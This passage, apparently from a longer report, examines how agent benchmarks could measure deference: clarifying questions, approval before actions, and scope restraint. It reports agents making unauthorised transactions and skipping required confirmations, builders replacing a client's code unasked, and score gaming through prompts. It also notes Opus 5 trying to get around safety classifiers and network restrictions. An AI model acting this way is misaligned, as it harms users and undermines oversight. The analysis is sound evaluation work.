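Poor deference results also look worse for a developer than low τ-bench scores. Readers take a score of 25% on banking tasks as a sign that the test is hard, but a 38% rate of unauthorised transactions looks like an admission of fault. A developer therefore has good reason to wait until it can show an improvement. OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra, for example, showed the older model's poor results next to Astra's much better ones.

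### A coding agent with a client

Developers might report deference more prominently if it were part of a score they already want to raise. Sierra's τ^τ-bench (pronounced "hyper-tau-bench"), released in September 2026, does this for clarification. The agent under test builds another agent that will serve customers.

Shi, Dhandhania and colleagues (2026), in *τ^τ-Bench*, start from the policies of the older τ-bench domains. They break each policy into single facts, such as the amount of a fee, and scatter these over the sort of records a business keeps: handbooks, chat transcripts, spreadsheets, email threads, recorded calls. In some tasks they take 20 to 25 requirements out of the records and give them to a simulated client, who reveals them only when asked. The builder has up to eight hours in a sealed workspace. It can message the client and try out its agent on conversations it writes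 itself. The finished agent then serves simulated customers on tasks that the builder never saw, and the builder's score is

S = max(0, average task reward − penalty)

The penalty applies only if the agent costs more to run than the client's budget allows.

The best of the six set-ups tested, Claude Opus 5 in Anthropic's coding program Claude Code, scored 23.9% on 53 tasks. Reference agents that an expert built with a model's help scored 82.2%, though the expert already knew the facts that the set-ups had to find.

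Messages to the client made up only 0.3% of the builders' tool calls, and no builder asked more than four questions. One builder searched three times for a missing memo about a minimum deposit, called the gap "inherent to the task" and delivered its agent without the figure. The client would have supplied the figure ($2,500) if asked. Another builder wrote its open questions in a planning file and never sent them.

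Builds that asked more questions scored much higher. Sierra's post about the test, *Hyper-𝜏-bench*, gives scores of 5% for builds that asked no questions, 15% for one question and 25% for two, counting only tasks on which the reference agents scored 95 to 100%. Across all tasks with a client, the paper gives 16% for builds that asked no questions and 50% for those that asked at least four.

This is a correlation, and other factors could explain it. Each set-up built one agent per task, and a stronger model may both ask more questions and build better agents. Every question the researchers saw followed a visible problem, such as two conflicting records, so the tasks that prompted questions may also have been easier in other ways. Banking could also skew the result. It accounts for 35 of the 53 tasks, and Opus 5 averaged only 5.9% there, so if builders asked fewer questions in banking, builds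 without questions would score worse even if asking made no difference. Running the same builder on the same task with and without an instruction to interview the client would test whether asking helps.

Even so, it would be odd if asking made no difference, because the client holds facts that exist nowhere else.

τ^τ-bench is a good candidate for launch posts. It is open, a pipeline grades it, it has one headline number with plenty of room to improve, and companies want coding agents that can build other agents. A full run costs about $3,000 at Opus 5's list prices, which is little for a frontier developer. But readers would learn very little from the headline number about how a model questions the client. In banking, the builders opened fewer than 80 of about 1,700 files, so a model could raise its score a lot just by reading more. The scoring also doesn't penalize questions, so a builder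 could send the client 200 messages without losing points.

The score does not measure whether the builder stays within scope while building the agent. In some tasks, the builder inherits the client's existing code. In every such build that the researchers audited, the builder replaced the inherited tools and agent entirely without first running the old code to see what worked, which a real client might have objected to.

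Sierra could easily report the share of the client's facts that each builder draws out by asking questions. The client's knowledge is a numbered list of facts, so the researchers already know which ones each builder obtained. If the leaderboard showed this share next to the pass rate, a developer whose model interviews clients well would have a result to advertise.

### Making one overstep cost the whole task

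Coding tests could also give developers a way to report scope restraint. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that grades whether the maintainer of a software project would merge an agent's change, meaning accept it into the project. Maintainers tend to reject a fix that also reorganises files nobody mentioned, so agents probably score better if they leave alone what they weren't asked to change. The test came out on 8 June 2026, and Anthropic gave it a section in the system card for Opus 5 less than seven weeks later.

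A legal test shows how to build in a stricter rule. In its version of Harvey's Legal Agent Benchmark, Artificial Analysis gives no credit for work that meets every grading criterion but contains a material hallucination. τ-bench could treat skipped confirmations the same way, with a third factor in the task reward:

r = r_action × r_output × r_approval

r_approval would be 1 if the customer had said yes before every write action that the policy says needs approval, and 0 otherwise. Sierra would have to decide whether one yes can cover three cancellations. Allowing this nearly halved one model's violation rate in the study by Yu, Kim and Choi. New scores would also not be comparable with old ones, though Sierra has accepted that before when correcting tasks.

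The gap between a model's scores with and without the third factor would give buyers an understandable measure of how often it succeeded without permission. A model that scored 90% without the factor and 70% with it would have reached the right result but skipped a required confirmation in 20% of its runs.

### A public test of when to ask

A direct test of how well agents ask questions can't just count them, because an agent that asked about everything would get the top score. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) gave three models 100 sessions each on office tasks with missing information. GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52% of its sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. Gemini's rate looks bad, but whether GPT-5.2's rate is better than Claude's depends on what the two models asked.

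Definitions also vary. *AM-Bench* (2026) counts a request for approval the same as a request for information, and counts it even if the agent continues without an answer, as GPT-6 Astra sometimes did in the UK institute's security exercise. To estimate results with clarification, it replaces the result of any run that contains a request with the model's average result from three runs with complete instructions. An agent that asked about one of four missing details would get the same credit as one that asked about all four.

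The strongest candidate is *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026), from the data company Scale AI. It uses 300 tasks that leading models could already do, half in programming and half in writing database queries. Annotators added three to five gaps to each task. One request is for the number of "quick pit stops" in a set of races, without a definition of "quick". Another is about schools in northern California but names schools in the south. The agent can discover most gaps only after it has started work.

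The agent can send questions to a tool that simulates a well-informed colleague. A language model behind the tool compares each question with the list of gaps, then returns either the missing fact or the words "irrelevant question". To rule out lucky guesses, the researchers kept only tasks that models without the tool passed at most 5% of the time.

The main measure, Ask-F1, combines two shares:

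precision = relevant questions / all questions asked

recall = gaps resolved / all gaps

Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

An agent that resolves four of five gaps by asking four questions has a precision of 1, a recall of 0.8 and an Ask-F1 of 0.89. If it needs 50 questions to resolve the same four gaps, its precision drops to 0.08 and its Ask-F1 to about 0.15.

The models of early 2026 did badly when they had to ask for missing facts. GPT-5.4 solved 86% of the database tasks in at least one of three attempts when it was given all the facts, but 17% when it had to ask, because it found fewer than a quarter of the missing facts. Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 91% to 39%.

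Newer models do far better. In early December 2026, Meta's Muse Wonder 1.0 led the leaderboard on Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* page with 79.7%, followed by Claude Fable 5.2 with 77.3%, a difference well within the margin of error. Meta bought 49% of Scale AI in 2025, which a rival might bring up. GPT-6 Astra scored 65.3%, about twice GPT-5.6 Sol's 32.3%. A figure like this would have supported what OpenAI wrote at launch about Astra's questions.

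No developer appears to have made HiL-Bench a headline result. Anthropic's card for Opus 5 came out about three months after the test and has no section on it.

Scale Labs reports two measures, Ask-F1 and pass@3, the share of tasks solved in at least one of three attempts. The leaderboard figures, which people will quote, are almost certainly pass@3, since most of them are whole numbers of tasks out of 300. An agent can't pass a task without finding every gap, so pass@3 penalizes an agent for failing to ask. Its flaw is that, unlike Ask-F1, it doesn't penalize needless questions, which waste the user's time.

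#### Gaming the score

If developers started competing on HiL-Bench, they would tune for it. *HiL-Dynamics* (Trinh, Luu and colleagues, 2026) shows how much tuning can change scores. It reports results from running the test inside commercial coding programs, with changes to the instructions and the tool for asking questions. With wording such as "you will fail this task if you do not ask", pass@3 for OpenAI's Codex rose from 7% to 53%, and its average number of questions rose from 0.5 to 4.7. For Claude Code, the best set of changes raised pass@3 only from 3% to 15%. A developer could therefore raise its score several-fold without changing the model, so readers would need to know the prompt to interpret the score, as with τ-bench.

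Training to the test is less of a worry if the skill carries over, because the developer has then also improved its product. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues trained a medium-sized open model using a version of Ask-F1 as the reward, and it got better at asking and at finishing tasks, including in the domain it hadn't trained on.

Every HiL-Bench task has at least three gaps, so asking nothing is never right. A model could learn to ask four good questions on every task and then bother users whose instructions were complete. This seems easy to fix, because Scale AI already has a complete version of each task. It could leave the question tool on for those versions and count the questions the model asks. A developer would then report both the share of gaps found when information is missing and the number of questions asked when nothing is missing. OpenAI and Anthropic already publish this kind of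 pair for refusals.

Requests for confirmation need to be treated separately from questions about missing information. If an agent in HiL-Bench asks "may I overwrite this file?", the tool will presumably label the question irrelevant because it matches no listed gap, and the agent's precision will fall. A model trained heavily to raise Ask-F1 might learn to stop asking for permission.

#### The user's time

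Asking costs people time, and a fair test has to allow for that. Let q be the chance that the agent's guess is right, L the time lost if it is wrong, and t the time that a question takes. Ignoring everything else, asking is worthwhile when

(1 − q) × L > t

Suppose a guess is 95% likely to be right and a question takes two minutes. Asking is just worth it if a wrong guess wastes an hour, because it saves three minutes of work on average, but not if a wrong guess wastes ten minutes, because it then saves only half a minute. Ask-F1 gives every missing piece of information equal weight, which is reasonable when lacking any one of them would make the task fail, but not in ordinary work. *LHAW* (2026), another test with missing information, tries to account more directly for the burden of asking. It flags agents that repeat a question, ask for something the instructions already contain, or ask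 three or more questions for little gain in performance.

This sum suits clarification better than confirmation, which a customer is owed however good the agent's guess.

Researchers haven't settled on one number. To evaluate a method for deciding when to ask, *CLEAT* (2026) uses four benchmarks with several kinds of score, among them success rates on τ²-bench and accuracy at judging whether an instruction leaves something out. A launch post has room for perhaps one of these. Here is how the main candidates compare with the tests that developers have used:

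| Test | Open to outsiders? | Room to improve | Rivals' scores | Does the headline figure count needless questions? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench telecom, August 2025 | Yes | Best published score 49% | Yes | No |
| τ³-bench banking, March 2026 | Yes | Best score 25.5% | Yes | No |
| OpenAI's workplace test, September 2026 | No | Little for Astra, at 2.4% unwanted outcomes | Only from OpenAI's own runs | No |
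| τ^τ-bench, September 2026 | Yes | Best score 23.9%, reference 82.2% | Six set-ups | No |
| HiL-Bench, December 2026 | 200 of 300 tasks | Best score 79.7% | About 40 entries | Ask-F1 does, pass@3 doesn't |

HiL-Bench may saturate soon. The models that did best in April solved about 90% of the database tasks and 85% of the programming tasks when they had all the facts. If the ceiling is still near those levels, the leading models can gain perhaps ten more points.

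### An index that developers don't control

An independent index could supply scores whether or not developers wanted them, as Artificial Analysis did for τ²-bench.

None of the tests on Artificial Analysis's current list focuses on whether agents ask questions or seek approval. The closest is AutomationBench-AA, which includes guardrails. But Artificial Analysis has shown some willingness to measure conduct separately from success. AA-Omniscience covers hallucination as well as factual recall, and AA-PersonalityBench grades models on 30 communication traits, regardless of whether their answers are correct.

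HiL-Bench would suit the index fairly well. Scale AI keeps 100 of the tasks private, which Artificial Analysis has said it wants, and uses the same surrounding software for every model. The choice of measure would matter more than whether the index included the benchmark. In Scale Labs' earlier results, GLM-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both solved about 20% of the tasks, so an index that used the pass rate would have scored them about the same. Their Ask-F1 scores, however, were 30% and 43%, respectively. GLM found fewer of the gaps and asked less precisely, but used the answers it got more efficiently to complete tasks.

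Adding a deference test to the Intelligence Index would probably put only mild pressure on developers. The index currently combines nine tests. With equal weights, a ten-point gain on the deference test would raise a model's total by about one point, and a buyer who saw only the total wouldn't know where the gain came from. A separate deference ranking would put more pressure on developers because it would show which model scored lowest.

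### What business customers pay for

Some businesses want agents that ask users questions. Cognition makes Devin, an AI software engineer that runs on other companies' models. Cognition's chief executive, Scott Wu, told Anthropic that users systematically leave things out of their requests, so an agent has to "ask the right questions back" or the whole job goes wrong from the start.

Cognition also values agents that can work unsupervised. Anthropic's *Working at the frontier* (2026) describes Claude Fable 5 as the first model that Silas Alberti, Cognition's head of research, would trust to leave running overnight. Both pieces are Anthropic's marketing, so they are better evidence of what Anthropic thinks will sell than of what customers want in general.

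Wu's and Alberti's wishes are compatible. Someone who leaves an agent working overnight would be happy to answer five questions in the evening but would not want to be asked any during the night. But "works through the night" is easier to advertise, and developers have plenty of completion scores to support it.

In customer service, pricing may discourage deference. According to Contrary Research, which writes about private companies for investors, Sierra's customers pay only when its agent successfully resolves a case. If a handover doesn't count as a resolution, Sierra earns nothing when the agent passes a difficult caller to a human, even when that is the right thing to do. Sierra's customers have a different interest because they bear the cost of wrong refunds. Their contracts could include some payment for justified handovers, but they would need a way to tell which handovers were justified,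 and the τ-bench score doesn't provide one.

Contrary Research also says that governance requirements now determine which supplier a business picks, and that Sierra meets them with audit records and control over policy. Businesses do want deference, then, but they look for it in the product around the model. For example, a bank that wants a human to approve every transfer over $1,000 can have a programmer write that rule into the software.

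The best argument against headline scores for the model is that its own habits seem not to matter if the product enforces approval. Builders in τ^τ-bench took the same approach, with 71% of the agents built by OpenAI's best set-up and 57% of those built by Anthropic's checking the model's output against policy rules in code. OpenAI's Auto-review likewise prevented most of Sol's unwanted outcomes.

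The argument is largely right about confirmation. A purchase that the software blocks until someone clicks "approve" is safer than one that depends on the model to request approval, and a buyer should want the score of the whole product. But an approval step covers only the actions that someone thought to list. It also can't detect an ambiguous request. If a customer with two trips says "cancel my trip" and the model picks the wrong one, the software will prompt her to approve that cancellation, and she may well click yes. The worse the model is at judging what people want, the more often the approval step interrupts them, until they approve everything without reading.

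Measures of clarification and scope restraint therefore tell a buyer more about the model than a confirmation score does.

### Disclosure rules written for disasters

The 2025 AI Agent Index, an academic survey of 30 prominent agents, found that most developers publish little about safety testing. Laws could lead them to publish more. California's SB 53 (the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act) and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI already shape what frontier developers disclose, and Anthropic's compliance framework covers both.

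SB 53, which California's governor signed in September 2025, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework for handling catastrophic risks and, when they deploy a new frontier model, a report summarising their assessment of those risks. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars in damage, from a single incident. One of the listed routes is a model that evades the control of its developer or user. An extreme failure of deference could therefore count, but an agent that rebooks a passenger without waiting for confirmation, or deletes a day's work, falls far below the threshold.

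The EU code is voluntary, though signing it is a recognised way to show compliance with the AI Act. Its safety chapter applies to the most capable models and requires developers to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. It lists misalignment with human intent as a tendency that can lead to such risks, so a developer could reasonably include tests of overstepping in its assessment. Developers send the full report to the EU's AI Office and publish a summary if one is needed to assess or reduce the risks.

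Neither set of rules requires a developer to publish how often its model asks before an ordinary purchase. The system cards also emphasize disasters. In Anthropic's Opus 5 card, the agentic safety chapter covers people misusing the model and prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions for the agent to follow. The card comes closest to covering everyday scope restraint in its alignment assessment, which reports that during internal use, Opus 5 occasionally tried to get around safety classifiers or network restrictions, and more rarely tried to get into a service illegitimately. This happened in fewer than 0.01% of monitored responses, and Anthropic says the model was trying to finish the user's task.

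A legislature could extend these rules to ordinary confirmation, but writing a particular test into law would be a mistake. The telecom test went from hard to saturated in months, and a statute naming it would have kept developers reporting a useless number for years. A law would stay useful longer if it required developers to publish any measure of unauthorised action they used in deciding on a release, along with the number of tasks and the instructions the model had.

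Even that duty would not have covered GPT-6.1 Astra if it applied only when a model is deployed, as SB 53's reporting requirement does, because OpenAI never deployed Astra.
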